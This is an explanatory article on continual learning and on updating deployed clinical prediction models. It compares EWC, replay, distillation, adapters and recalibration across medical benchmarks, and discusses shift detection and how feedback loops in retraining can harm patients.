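Ryan King and colleagues compared the two methods in *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability*. They trained models on MIMIC-III, which contains records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and then on data from one of four American regions in eICU, a database covering many hospitals. Each test involved only one transfer, so the results don't show how the methods perform when a model learns from several hospitals in turn.

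The regions differ in what staff measure and how often. In the Northeast, staff recorded a total Glasgow coma score, which rates consciousness, an average of 0.50 times per hour. The rate was 0.23 in the South and about 0.11 in the Midwest and West. The Midwest data contain no readings for capillary refill, a quick test of circulation. When a value is missing, the software fills in the last recorded value or a normal one, and a separate input marks it as filled in. The model can therefore learn local charting habits. For example, it might associate frequent consciousness checks with sicker patients, which would cause errors in a region where such checks are routine.

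The models performed four tasks. They predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, and predicted every hour whether the patient would die within the next 24 hours (decompensation). They also estimated the remaining length of stay and identified which of 25 conditions a patient had (phenotyping). Each score below is a per-source average, which is the mean of the AUROC on MIMIC-III patients and the AUROC on the new region's patients after training on both. The combined method uses EWC and a modified form of replay.

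| Task and region | Plain training | EWC | Replay | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenotyping, South | 0.662 | 0.662 | 0.728 | 0.744 |
| Phenotyping, Midwest | 0.661 | 0.658 | 0.720 | 0.731 |
| Phenotyping, West | 0.669 | 0.679 | 0.725 | 0.732 |
| Phenotyping, Northeast | 0.677 | 0.679 | 0.718 | 0.722 |
| Decompensation, South | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| Decompensation, Midwest | 0.768 | 0.753 | 0.777 | 0.793 |
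| Decompensation, West | 0.800 | 0.806 | 0.789 | 0.797 |
| Decompensation, Northeast | 0.864 | 0.865 | 0.839 | 0.850 |

Replay clearly helped with phenotyping, the task on which the data sets differ most. In MIMIC-III, 32% of patients had a diagnosis of coronary atherosclerosis, compared with 1% to 4% in the eICU regions. Such a large gap probably reflects how hospitals record diagnoses as well as which patients they treat. Death rates were much closer, at 13% in MIMIC-III and 9% to 14% in the eICU regions, and the combined method beat plain training by only 0.014 to 0.024 at predicting death.

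No method was consistently best for predicting decompensation. Replay did worse than plain training in the West and Northeast, and EWC did worse in the Midwest. For length of stay, every method beat plain training, but the results were still poor. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.33 on MIMIC-III before the transfer, and the combined method averaged between 0.18 and 0.23 afterwards.

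Almost all of the combined method's advantage in phenotyping came from the modified replay, which on its own scored within 0.004 of the combined method in every region. The modification shows each stored patient at most once per pass and reverses the weights on new and stored patients. With two sources, both weights are one half, so reversing them changes nothing. The improvement over ordinary replay, from 0.728 to 0.741 in the South, must therefore come from showing stored patients less often.

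EWC's weak phenotyping results may partly reflect its tuning, since the researchers tried only λ values of 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the importance values F are tiny, λF stays near zero and EWC reduces to plain training, which its scores resemble. Their version also calculates F from a buffer of stored patient data, so it loses EWC's main privacy advantage. King and colleagues acknowledge that every method they tested requires some patient data to pass between hospitals.

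A per-source average also doesn't show whether a method forgot less or learned more. Before the transfer, the phenotyping model's AUROC on MIMIC-III was 0.763. The combined method's average of 0.744 in the South could mean 0.76 on MIMIC-III and 0.73 in the South, with almost nothing forgotten, or 0.70 and 0.79, in which case the model forgot a lot but learned the new data well. The Boston hospital would want to know which is true before accepting the updated model.

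### Distillation uses the old model's outputs

Distillation needs only the model that arrives. Hospital B keeps a frozen copy, runs its own patients through it, and trains the new version to match both the recorded outcomes and the frozen copy's predictions:

L = L_new + α · D(old prediction, new prediction),

where D measures the disagreement between the two and α sets its weight. The best-known version is Learning without Forgetting (LwF).

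Distillation can preserve only the old model's behaviour on cases like those seen at hospital B. In the earlier example, a referral centre's X-rays often show spinal implants. If hospital B has no such patients, distillation there does little to keep the model accurate on those images.

Distillation also preserves errors. In the first section's example, patients with a high score had a 60% risk at hospital A but a 24% risk at B. If α is 1 and the loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice for predicting probabilities, the new model minimizes the loss for this group by predicting the average, 42%. That is too low for A and too high for B. Models trained with replay or EWC would also predict a risk between those of the two hospitals, unless the hospital is one of the model's inputs.

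Distillation gives hospital B no information about individual patients at hospital A beyond what it could extract from the model file. The privacy risk is therefore the same as in plain sequential training.

### Adapters give each hospital its own part

An adapter is a small set of new parameters added to a frozen network. If z stands for the features that the frozen network computes from an image, a simple adapter replaces them with

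A(z) = z + g(z),

where g is a small network trained on one hospital's data. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead adds a correction to a layer's weights, built by multiplying two thin matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, full fine-tuning changes a million weights, whereas LoRA with a rank of 8 trains only 16,000.

If hospital A's adapter stays frozen, training at hospital B cannot change A's predictions. However, A gains nothing from B's patients, and B's adapter may gain little from A's patients. Keeping a separate copy of the whole model for each hospital gives the same protection but takes far more storage. *Lifelong nnUNet*, a post introducing the framework of that name, describes a related practice of giving each domain its own final layers, or head. An old head can still stop working well if the shared layers underneath keep training.

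This approach also requires choosing the right adapter for each X-ray. This is easy within one hospital, because the hospital knows where it took the X-ray. It is harder when a central service reads images without knowing their source, or when a new hospital matches none of the existing adapters.

Kavitha, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *CARL-CXR*, tested a small extra network, the router, that automatically chooses which adapter to use for each image. They kept the main network frozen and trained one adapter on MIMIC-CXR and then another on CheXpert, two large public collections of chest X-rays. The AUROC on MIMIC-CXR was 0.752 before training on CheXpert. The table shows the AUROC after training on both. Except for the adapter method's row, the results assume that the user knows which collection an image came from.

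| Method | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 0.645 | Not reported |
| Distillation (LwF) | 0.707 | 0.823 |
| Adapters with a router | 0.740 | 0.748 |
| Training on both at once | 0.740 | 0.730 |

Adapters forgot least, but distillation had the higher average (0.765 against 0.744), possibly because it continued from what the model had learned on MIMIC-CXR, while the new adapter started from scratch. A hospital contributing the CheXpert images would prefer distillation, and one contributing the MIMIC-CXR images would prefer adapters.

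Kavitha and colleagues report that LwF forgot 6 times as much as their method and EWC 11 times as much, but the AUROCs above give ratios of about 4 and 9. They ran each experiment with only one random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown.

The router is the weakest part of the system. It chose the right adapter for 65.6% of MIMIC-CXR images and 64.7% of CheXpert images, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The paper reports 75.0% overall, but its counts give 3,815 correct out of 5,827, or 65.5%. The reported AUROC of 0.75 for images of unknown source covers only correctly routed images. It excludes the third of images sent to the wrong adapter, for which doctors using such a system would also receive predictions.

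Adapters protect privacy best when each hospital keeps its own, because then nothing trained on its patients leaves the hospital. A shared service, however, has to collect all the adapters. In this system, the router also forgot earlier collections unless it replayed stored features from them, which brings back part of replay's privacy risk.

### Longer sequences and other kinds of data

Two recent benchmarks used longer sequences, though their steps were cancer types and text tasks rather than hospitals. *ConSurv* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to predict survival in four cancers, one after another, from microscope slides and genetic data. It measured accuracy with the C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that the model puts in the right order. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance.

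Plain fine-tuning, which has no protection against forgetting, averaged 0.572 across the four cancers. EWC (0.565) and simple replay (0.561) did slightly worse. Training a separate LoRA module for each cancer led to the least forgetting, almost none, but its average of 0.584 was below distillation's 0.591. The researchers' own method, ConSurv, averaged 0.601, and training on all four cancers together reached 0.611.

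These differences are small compared with the spread of results for each method, which was between 0.017 and 0.055. The data sets had only 373 to 955 patients each. This is too little evidence to conclude that EWC and replay do harm here, but there is no sign that they helped. Yu and colleagues think that methods designed for one type of data fail to preserve the links between slides and genes. Their own system, which has shared and cancer-specific parts, averaged 0.585 without any stored patient data and 0.601 with replay. That increase is also within the spread, so it is weak support for storing genetic data on past patients.

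In *MedCL-Bench*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models on ten biomedical text tasks, such as answering research questions and finding drug interactions, and repeated the training with the tasks in eight different orders. The table gives the average accuracy across all ten tasks at the end of training, with the lowest and highest results over the eight orders.

| Method | Final average accuracy |
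|---|---|
| Plain training | 19–36% |
| EWC | 41–56% |
| Equal penalty on changing any parameter | 52–70% |
| Replay of generated examples | 48–55% |
| Replay of stored examples | 58–64% |
| Adapters | 72–73% |
| Training on all tasks together | 75–77% |

Forgetting was much more severe in this benchmark than in most of the hospital comparisons, probably because each task had its own set of possible answers. EWC did better than plain training in every task order, but a simpler penalty that treats all parameters as equally important beat it every time. EWC's importance weights seem to have made the penalty worse here.

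Replay stored only five examples per task, so a larger buffer might have done better. Replacing the stored examples with ones generated by the model avoids sending real records, but it was less accurate, and a generator can still reproduce parts of its training data. Adapters came closest to joint training, partly because a drug-interaction question looks nothing like a yes-or-no research question, which makes choosing the right module far easier than it was for chest X-rays. Training few parameters was not enough to prevent forgetting, as a LoRA variant that trained only 2.5 million finished between 35% and 48%.

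Replay also took roughly four to nine times as much computing as plain training. Joint training on all the data took about twice as much as plain training for the main model and around six times as much for the largest one. If a developer can legally gather all the data in one place, joint training may therefore be more accurate than replay and require less computing. However, the joint training figures are for a single run, and retraining from scratch after every new task would take several times more computing.

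The ranking also depended on the model. The main results come from T5-base, which has 222 million parameters. Zeng and colleagues also ran a shorter test, with one task order, on Qwen-0.6B, which has a different design. The accuracy of adapters fell from 68% to 60%, while that of plain training rose from 23% to 41%. The best method for one network may not be the best for another, so a hospital should test the methods on the network it plans to use.

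### Federated learning and local adaptation

In federated learning, the hospitals train the model at the same time instead of one after another, and a server averages their parameters after each round. Each hospital's patients therefore influence the model in every round. If a hospital leaves, though, later rounds can overwrite what the model learned there. The averaged model can also perform poorly at an unusual hospital, as it did on the PTB-XL collection in the ECG study.

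*Progress in sepsis prediction models* notes that federated learning lets hospitals train a common model without sharing raw patient data, but the server still receives an update from every hospital in every round. An update based on a few patients can reveal more about them than a finished model trained on thousands. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that gives the server only the sum of the updates, reduces this risk, but the final model can still leak information about its training patients.

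A hospital can also download a shared foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, and train an adapter or a full copy on its own patients' data. This is site-specific fine-tuning with a more general starting point. Nothing needs to leave the hospital, so its patients get stronger privacy protection than under any method that passes on a trained model. Patients in the foundation model's original training data get no extra protection.

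Local adaptation cannot cause forgetting at other hospitals, but it also means that no hospital benefits from other hospitals' patient data. In the breathing-tube study, training at other hospitals accounted for about a third of the improvement. With a better foundation model, training at other hospitals might help less.

Local adaptation also ties each hospital to one version of the foundation model. An adapter corrects the features of the network it was trained with, and a new release may compute different features from the same X-ray. Each hospital then has to retrain its adapter and repeat its local validation, or stay on the old version.

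## When to update a deployed model, and on which data

A hospital that uses a model must decide when to update it, how far back the training data should reach, and how much of the model to change. The smallest change is recalibration, which corrects the predicted risks but keeps patients in the same order of risk. A larger change retrains a neural network's final layer, and the largest retrains every parameter. Replay, EWC and similar methods limit how much of the model's earlier learning an update erases, but an update at the wrong time or on the wrong patients can still make the model worse.

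### What should trigger an update

The simplest approach is to update the model on a fixed schedule. Updating every three months needs no monitoring and lets staff plan the testing. However, a sudden change can cause errors for almost three months before the next update, and when little has changed, the hospital takes on the risks of an update for little benefit.

Hospitals know in advance when some changes will happen. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance*, cite a finding that models predicting death in MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive-care database, suddenly lost AUROC when the record system changed in 2008. A hospital plans such a switch months ahead, so it can arrange to test its model on the new records from the first day.

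Falling accuracy is a more direct trigger, but a hospital can measure accuracy only once it knows the outcomes. If a model predicts death within two weeks, the hospital must wait two weeks to score today's predictions. Some labels also need a chart review or a radiologist. Rare outcomes make the wait longer. A small hospital might need months to admit 1,000 patients. If 100 of them die and the AUROC is about 0.85, its 95% margin of error is roughly 0.05 either way, so a real drop of 0.05 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

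A drop in accuracy also doesn't prove that an update would help. The second version of Epic's sepsis model was less accurate among patients needing immediate care. If a hospital began to admit more such patients, the model's AUROC would probably fall, but a newly trained model might do no better.

Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) avoid this problem in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*. They train one model on earlier data and another on later data, then test both on the later data. With S for a score such as AUROC,

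Gain from updating = S(new model, recent patients) − S(old model, recent patients).

They applied this idea to 242 health outcomes between 2015 and 2020, which gave 1,010 prediction tasks. The older model stopped being the best choice for the whole population in only 9.7% of tasks, but 93.0% of tasks had some subgroup affected by a shift. The 93.0% figure is harder to interpret, because a search through many subgroups can find small ones where updating matters little overall. The data were also insurance claims, which are billing records, so models that use laboratory results may need updates more or less often.

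### Detecting a shift without outcome labels

A deployed model's outputs are available before the labels are. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, therefore recommends monitoring the model's inputs, its confidence and the distribution of its predicted risks while labels are missing. It combines this monitoring with periodic tests on newly collected patient data.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, built a detector of this kind for a model that predicts death in hospital. It runs the model on samples of past and recent patients, then tests whether the two sets of outputs could have come from the same distribution. This is simpler than comparing all 91 model inputs, and a change in an input that the model ignores raises no alarm. Other detectors compare attributions instead of outputs.

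The test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let u and u′ be the outputs for two random past patients and v and v′ the outputs for two random recent patients. Then

MMD² = E[k(u, u′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2 · E[k(u, v)],

where E is an average over pairs of patients and k measures how similar two outputs are. A common choice is

k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical outputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. The number σ sets how close two outputs must be to count as similar. If the two groups have the same distribution, a past patient and a recent patient are on average as similar as two patients from one group, and MMD² is zero. With this choice of k, any difference between the distributions makes MMD² positive, even if their means are equal.

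Suppose hospitals A and B from the first section's example are the same hospital in two different years. The shares of patients with high, medium and low scores were 20%, 30% and 50% in the first year and 12.5%, 30% and 57.5% in the second. Let k be 1 if two patients have the same score and 0 otherwise. Two randomly chosen patients have the same score with probability 0.380 if both are from the first year, 0.436 if both are from the second, and 0.4025 if one is from each. MMD² is therefore 0.380 + 0.436 − 2 × 0.4025, or about 0.011.

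Real samples always differ a little by chance. To judge whether 0.011 is more than chance, one can pool the patients and divide them at random into two groups many times. The p-value is the share of these divisions in which MMD² is at least as large as the observed value. Chance would produce a difference this large about a third of the time with 100 patients from each year, but almost never with 1,000 from each. In a very large sample, even a shift too small to affect anyone's care can be statistically significant.

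A detected shift is not always harmful. In this example it is, because the model now predicts three times as many cases as occur. But suppose the scores had changed by the same amount because the hospital began to treat more young patients, whose risks the model predicts correctly. The detector would raise the same alarm even though the hospital would have nothing to fix.

The detector can also miss concept shift. If a new treatment halves the number of deaths, MMD² can stay at zero while the predicted risks are twice as high as they should be. An alarm is a good reason to collect labels quickly, but a hospital still has to check accuracy and calibration when there is no alarm.

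A daily test with a p-value threshold of 0.01 would raise about five false alarms over 18 months if nothing had changed, and these would tend to cluster if consecutive tests shared most of their patients. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study, describes detectors that use CUSUM charts instead. The charts add up deviations from the expected value over time, so a small but lasting change can trigger an alarm even if no single day looks unusual.

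### What the detector found at seven Toronto hospitals

Subasri and colleagues used records from the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. Their model is an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes measurements in time order. Each day, it uses laboratory results, imaging reports, blood transfusions and administrative details to predict whether a patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks.

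The paper gives 143,049 as the number of patients. This is probably the number of admissions, because the patient encounters at the seven hospitals in the 2023 preprint, *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts for the responsible deployment*, add up to exactly 143,049. About 10% of the admissions ended in death.

The researchers first compared several detectors on artificial shifts, such as random noise added to the data, and chose MMD on the model's outputs. They then applied it to real differences between patients, hospitals and periods.

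| Comparison | Shift detected |
|---|---|
| Men and women | No |
| Patients under 65 | Yes, and larger in younger groups |
| Admission from a nursing home or acute care institution | Yes |
| Model from community hospitals, used at academic hospitals | Yes |
| Model from academic hospitals, used at community hospitals | No |
| Switch to high-sensitivity troponin tests at two hospitals | No |
| Change in the number of BNP or D-dimer tests at one hospital | Yes |
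| COVID-19 pandemic as a whole | No |
| Two-week periods in April 2020 | Yes |

Models transferred better from academic to community hospitals than in the other direction. In their preprint, Subasri and colleagues report that AUROC fell by 1.1% when a model from the academic hospitals was used at the community ones, and by 4.0% in the reverse case. Academic hospitals may treat a wider range of illnesses, which would prepare a model for simpler settings. But the academic group also had five hospitals to the community group's two, and more than twice as many admissions. Location differed too, with the academic hospitals in the central city and the community hospitals in the suburbs. The study can't show which of these differences explains the result, so hospitals in other cities should not assume that academic models always transfer well.

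Changes in routine laboratory testing can affect a model's performance. At one hospital, the numbers of BNP tests (used to look for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (used to look for blood clots) changed. The model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease, and after the BNP change it fell by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system. The reported uncertainty covers variation across five training runs with different random starting values, but not the uncertainty from having few patients in a subgroup, so the largest drops may be partly noise.

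The switch to high-sensitivity troponin, a test for heart damage, caused no detectable shift. The model may have relied so little on troponin that its outputs barely changed. The pandemic result probably depends on the length of the test window. A test over the whole period mixes a few abnormal weeks with many ordinary ones, which can hide a short disruption that two-week windows reveal.

The study also found that more training data did not always help. Results at academic hospitals steadily worsened as the model was fine-tuned on more community-hospital data. The best model for one academic hospital was trained without data from another. The two hospitals had very different shares of patients in the diagnostic group for which the model was least accurate, a group made up mainly of people receiving palliative care.

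### Which data to use for the update

Subasri and colleagues compared update strategies in what they call a simulated prospective evaluation. In 2022, they replayed stored records from March 2019 to August 2020 day by day, so no clinician acted on the updated predictions and no updated model influenced the records that followed.

Updating the model when a shift was detected worked better than updating it at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. The best settings were a p-value threshold of 0.01 and 1,000 encounters per test. Training on all recent encounters worked better than training only on those the model had predicted correctly or had flagged as high risk. One likely reason is that a model trained only on its correct predictions can't learn from its errors. Longer training caused overfitting and catastrophic forgetting.

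The paper is less clear about how far back the training data should reach. It reports the best results from "updating every 120 days" with data from the previous 60 days, but 120 days was not among the fixed intervals tested, and a shift-triggered update has no fixed interval. The preprint describes tests of two other settings, first the amount of recent data used for training (7 to 270 days) and then a delay to allow for late labels (up to 120 days). The two reported numbers probably follow the same order, which would mean that each update used 120 days of admissions, ending 60 days before the update.

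If so, an update on 1 April 2020 would have used admissions from early October to the end of January, before the first wave of COVID-19 reached Toronto's wards. A label-free detector can raise an alarm within days, but the hospital can't retrain the model on the new period until it has labelled data from it. Until then, it may be safer to warn staff or pause the alerts, as the University of Michigan did with its sepsis model.

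The best amount of past data to train on depends on when the last important change occurred. Suppose five patients with a particular score arrive each day, and 60 days ago a new treatment cut their risk from 20% to 10%. The last 60 days provide 300 patients and an estimate of about 10%, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Using the last 120 days doubles the number of patients but includes those from before the treatment, so the estimate is about 15%. Using only the last 20 days also excludes those earlier patients, but it leaves 100 patients and a standard error of 3 points. In the Toronto preprint, performance improved with longer training windows up to a point and declined beyond about 180 days.

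The settings need testing on other data. The preprint lists seven training windows, four label delays, four p-value thresholds, six sample sizes and three lengths of training. Neither version describes a separate period for choosing among them, so the researchers appear to have selected the best settings on the same 18 months they used to report the gain. That would make the results look better than a hospital could expect in its next 18 months. Selecting settings this way would also favour shift-triggered updating over calendar-based updating, for which they tried only four intervals.

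### An implausible gain over the locked model

The published paper reports that shift-triggered updating raised AUROC by 0.44 over a locked model during the pandemic (standard deviation 0.02, p = 0.007). This is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the locked model's AUROC could have been at most 0.56, close to chance. If the updated model had an AUROC of 0.87, the highest value the paper gives for any diagnostic group, the locked model's would have been 0.43, worse than chance. Yet the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups for which the paper gives figures.

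The preprint reports that updating improved performance but gives no figure for the gain. No correction notice seems to have appeared. The printed number could have a misplaced decimal point, which would make the true gain 0.044, or it could be a percentage printed as a proportion. Neither version confirms either guess.

The p-value can't show how large the gain was, because it comes from a Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the rank order of the results. If every updated run beat every locked run, a gain of 0.044 would produce the same p-value as a gain of 0.44. The study therefore gives some support for updating during a sudden shift, but its estimate of the benefit is unusable until the researchers explain it.

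### When recalibration is enough

Recalibration changes the predicted risks with a simple formula:

log-odds(new risk) = a + b · log-odds(old risk).

The hospital estimates a and b from recent patients with known outcomes. Changing a raises or lowers all the risks together, and a value of b below 1 makes the predictions less extreme. As long as b is positive, patients stay in the same order of predicted risk, so AUROC does not change.

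In the first section's example, where a single factor of 0.21 corrected the odds, b is 1 and a is the logarithm of 0.21, about −1.56. With 1,000 labelled patients from B, 50 of whom have the outcome, the 95% interval for the factor would run from about 0.16 to 0.28. This is precise enough to show that the old risks are far too high and to remove most of the error. Retraining requires estimating far more numbers. A network the size of the one used in Toronto has roughly 245,000 parameters, 129 of them in its final layer.

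In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis and colleagues developed seven models that predict kidney injury in hospital and tested them on patients from the following nine years. All seven continued to rank patients about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. Much of this was linked to a change in how often kidney injury occurred. When a model still ranks patients well and only the overall risk has changed, recalibrating it may be enough.

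The Toronto results suggest that recalibration would sometimes not be enough. When AUROC drops because doctors order different tests, the model ranks patients less accurately, and no choice of a and positive b can change that ranking. Retraining the final layer can reweight the features the model already computes, but if the hospital introduces a test the model has never used, the earlier layers must change too.

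Subasri and colleagues compared their updated model with an unchanged one, but not with a recalibrated one. They reported AUROC, area under the precision-recall curve, sensitivity and positive predictive value, but not calibration. A hospital could make the missing comparison by recalibrating the old model, retraining a copy, and testing both on recent patients whose data were used for neither step. If the retrained copy does not rank patients better, the hospital can keep the recalibrated model and avoid the risk of forgetting.

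## How an update can harm patients while average accuracy holds or rises

Recalibration and retraining fit a model to the recorded outcomes of recent patients. If the model was in use at the time, its alerts influenced some of those outcomes, so an update can pass its tests and still lead to worse care. An update can also change the model's advice for individual patients, or increase its errors in a small group, without lowering the average score.

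### How successful treatment makes sick patients look safe

Suppose 100 patients arrive each year with the same readings, and 40 of them would die without extra treatment. A model trained on records from before its deployment predicts a 40% risk for each. The alert threshold is 30%, so staff treat all 100, and 20 die instead of 40. The developers then retrain the model on that year's records, and it now predicts a 20% risk. This is below the threshold, so the alerts stop, and 40 patients die the next year.

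An ordinary test on the latest records would favour this update, because 20 deaths occurred and the new version predicts 20, while the old version predicts 40 and looks badly calibrated. Recalibrating the old version would do the same harm, because it would also lower the predicted risk to 20%. Staff deciding whether to treat a patient need to know the risk without extra treatment, which the old version estimates. The new version instead estimates the risk for patients who get the treatment.

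If the developers retrain again after the year without alerts, the model will predict 40% once more, and deaths will alternate between 20 and 40. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed such sequences. Let ρ be the predicted risk and h(ρ) the risk that remains after staff have acted on it. Each version learns the result of the one before:

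ρ_new = h(ρ_old).

Higher predictions prompt more treatment, so h falls as ρ rises. If h falls steeply enough, the predictions end up oscillating between two values, but if it falls gently, they settle at a value that already accounts for the treatment it prompts.

For example, suppose staff adjust the amount of treatment to the predicted risk, so that h(ρ) = 0.4 − 0.5ρ. A prediction of 40% still cuts the risk to 20%. Successive versions predict 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and so on, and settle near 27%. Predicted and observed risk then agree, but about 27 of the 100 patients die each year, compared with 20 under the first version.

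### How a false alarm confirms itself

A prediction can also bring about the outcome it forecasts. In an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a high predicted risk of death leads staff to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die even with full treatment. A model flags 60 of them as likely to die, along with 180 of the 900 who would survive. If 18 of those 180 die because staff switch them to palliative care, the records show 118 deaths, 78 of them among flagged patients. The 18 deaths caused by false alarms raise the model's measured sensitivity from 60% to 66% and its PPV from 25% to 33%.

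In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this effect with 31,269 intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston database. They assumed that every false alarm in the new data became a recorded death. Without this feedback loop, a regularly updated model had a higher AUROC than a locked one, but the locked model did better when the loop was included.

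In another test, the false positive rate started at 20% and kept rising over 50 updates while AUROC stayed stable. The false labels raised predicted risks without much changing how patients ranked, so more survivors crossed the alert threshold. Resetting the threshold after each update did not solve the problem, because the data used to reset it contained the same false labels.

Refitting the model on only the past year's data was among the worst strategies, although earlier research on the same hospital's records had found it the best way to adapt to the new record system in 2008. Recent data help when conditions have changed independently of the model, but do harm when the model has distorted the data. A hospital can't tell which has happened from a fall in calibration alone.

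Adam and colleagues describe their simulation as a worst-case analysis. False positives rose more slowly when the simulated clinicians sometimes relied on their own judgement. Dropping the record of every flagged patient before retraining worked almost as well as an ideal method that removes only the false labels. But in the example with 100 treated patients, this would remove all 100 records, and the model would have no recent data on the patients at highest risk.

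### How much damage retraining does in simulations

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used data on 130,000 patients from the Boston hospital and the Mount Sinai system in New York to simulate alerts that save lives. They divided the Boston records into ten periods and, after each one, retrained a model that predicts death in intensive care. In each period, they relabeled a share of the correctly predicted deaths as survivals.

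When alerts prevented only 5% of these deaths, one retraining lowered AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of deaths, specificity (the share of survivors without an alert) fell from 44% to 27%. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. According to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the final published study found that the model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one retraining.

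This is a large effect for so few prevented deaths. Among 1,000 patients with 100 deaths, such a model would correctly predict about 90 of the deaths, and preventing 5% of those changes only four or five records. But the simulation also included neglect, in which 1% of the patients whom the model correctly predicted to survive died. That adds about four deaths among patients with low scores, and the threshold has to be much lower to flag them. If the comparison model had no simulated neglect, much of the damage may come from neglect rather than successful treatment. Increasing the share of prevented deaths tenfold, to 50%, lowered the average specificity over all retrainings only from 48% to 41%, which also suggests that something else contributed.

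One model can also distort the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated alerts for kidney injury that prevented some later deaths, then trained a new model to predict death. Its AUROC never fell below 0.83, compared with 0.86 without the alerts, but its specificity fell from 63% to as low as 54%. A newly built model could therefore have this problem before it is ever updated.

### Three ways to recover the untreated risk

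In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track the patients whose care a prediction has affected. Developers could then give the next model this information as an input or exclude those patients from its training data. In the retraining simulation, these remedies mostly restored the area under the precision-recall curve but not the lost specificity.

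Treatment records can also mislead. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of PREDICT, a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk that includes blood-pressure medication as an input. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, it estimates a five-year risk of 15% if she takes the medication and 11% if she doesn't. The higher estimate probably reflects the history of high blood pressure that leads doctors to prescribe the medication, not an effect of the medication itself. The model does not include that history.

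Training only on untreated patients has a similar problem. Suppose doctors override the alert for 20 of the 100 patients because those patients look well, and two of the 20 die. A model trained on those 20 would predict a 10% risk for everyone with the same readings, although the average untreated risk is 40%.

*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) tested the model's own earlier prediction as another input. Adding it greatly improved accuracy in simulations, but the result depended heavily on how the system used the predictions. A system that chooses whichever prediction is most likely to come true may cause too much or too little treatment. In the palliative-care example, a prediction of death could be very accurate because it leads to death.

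*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding risk scores from a hold-out set of patients, chosen at random to avoid confounding. Staff treat them according to ordinary practice, and the developers train the next version of the model only on these patients' outcomes.

To estimate the 40% risk to within 10 percentage points either way, the hold-out set would need about 92 patients like those in the example. About 18 of them would die who would have survived with an alert. That is almost as many as the 20 extra deaths in a year without alerts, and would be very hard to justify if the hospital already knew the alerts worked that well. A real model would pool information from patients with different readings and need fewer of each kind.

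Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that a hold-out set can still be the more ethical choice, because it confines the harm to one group, while a biased score affects everyone. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the total harm can grow in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. Eight times as many patients would then mean only four times the harm, so a hold-out set suits a national score better than a small hospital's. In their main example, which is milder than the one here, a score helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. Women in the hold-out set would still get the usual care. The argument assumes that the underlying risks change over time. If they don't, the hospital can keep the first version of the score and needs no hold-out set.

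A third approach, prediction under interventions, estimates each patient's risk with and without a specified treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues explain that this requires data on when treatment started and stopped and on the factors that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome. It also assumes that no important factor is missing, which the data can't fully confirm. If staff treat every flagged patient, no statistical adjustment can show what would have happened to those patients without treatment. Randomised trials avoid confounding, but they are often small and exclude many ordinary patients.

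The more a model changes outcomes, the less its developers can learn from those outcomes about untreated risk. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) derive a general trade-off of this kind between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

### How two equally accurate versions can disagree about patients

Even without a feedback loop, retraining can change the prediction for a patient whose condition has stayed the same. The flip rate is the share of patients whose yes-or-no prediction differs between consecutive versions:

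Flip rate = (1/N) · Σ [old prediction for patient i ≠ new prediction for patient i],

where the bracket equals 1 if the predictions differ and 0 if they match.

Suppose the old and new versions each classify 900 of 1,000 patients correctly, so both have 90% accuracy. The flip rate is zero if they are wrong about the same 100 patients, but 20% if they are wrong about two entirely different groups of 100, because the update corrects 100 errors and introduces 100 new ones. AUROC can also stay the same when predictions flip. This happens if two patients who both later die swap scores and only one of the scores is above the alert threshold.

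Some flips are improvements, so a hospital should count new errors and corrections separately. It also helps to know which predictions depend on chance. To measure this, developers draw many random samples from the same training records, train a model on each, and see how often the models agree about a patient. Self-consistency is the probability that two of these models give the same prediction. If a share p of them predict "yes",

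Self-consistency = p² + (1 − p)².

Self-consistency is 1 if all the models agree, 0.82 if 90% of them agree, and 0.5 if they split evenly. A prediction with low self-consistency is called arbitrary, because a slightly different sample of past patients could have reversed it.

### Four ways to update a glucose model

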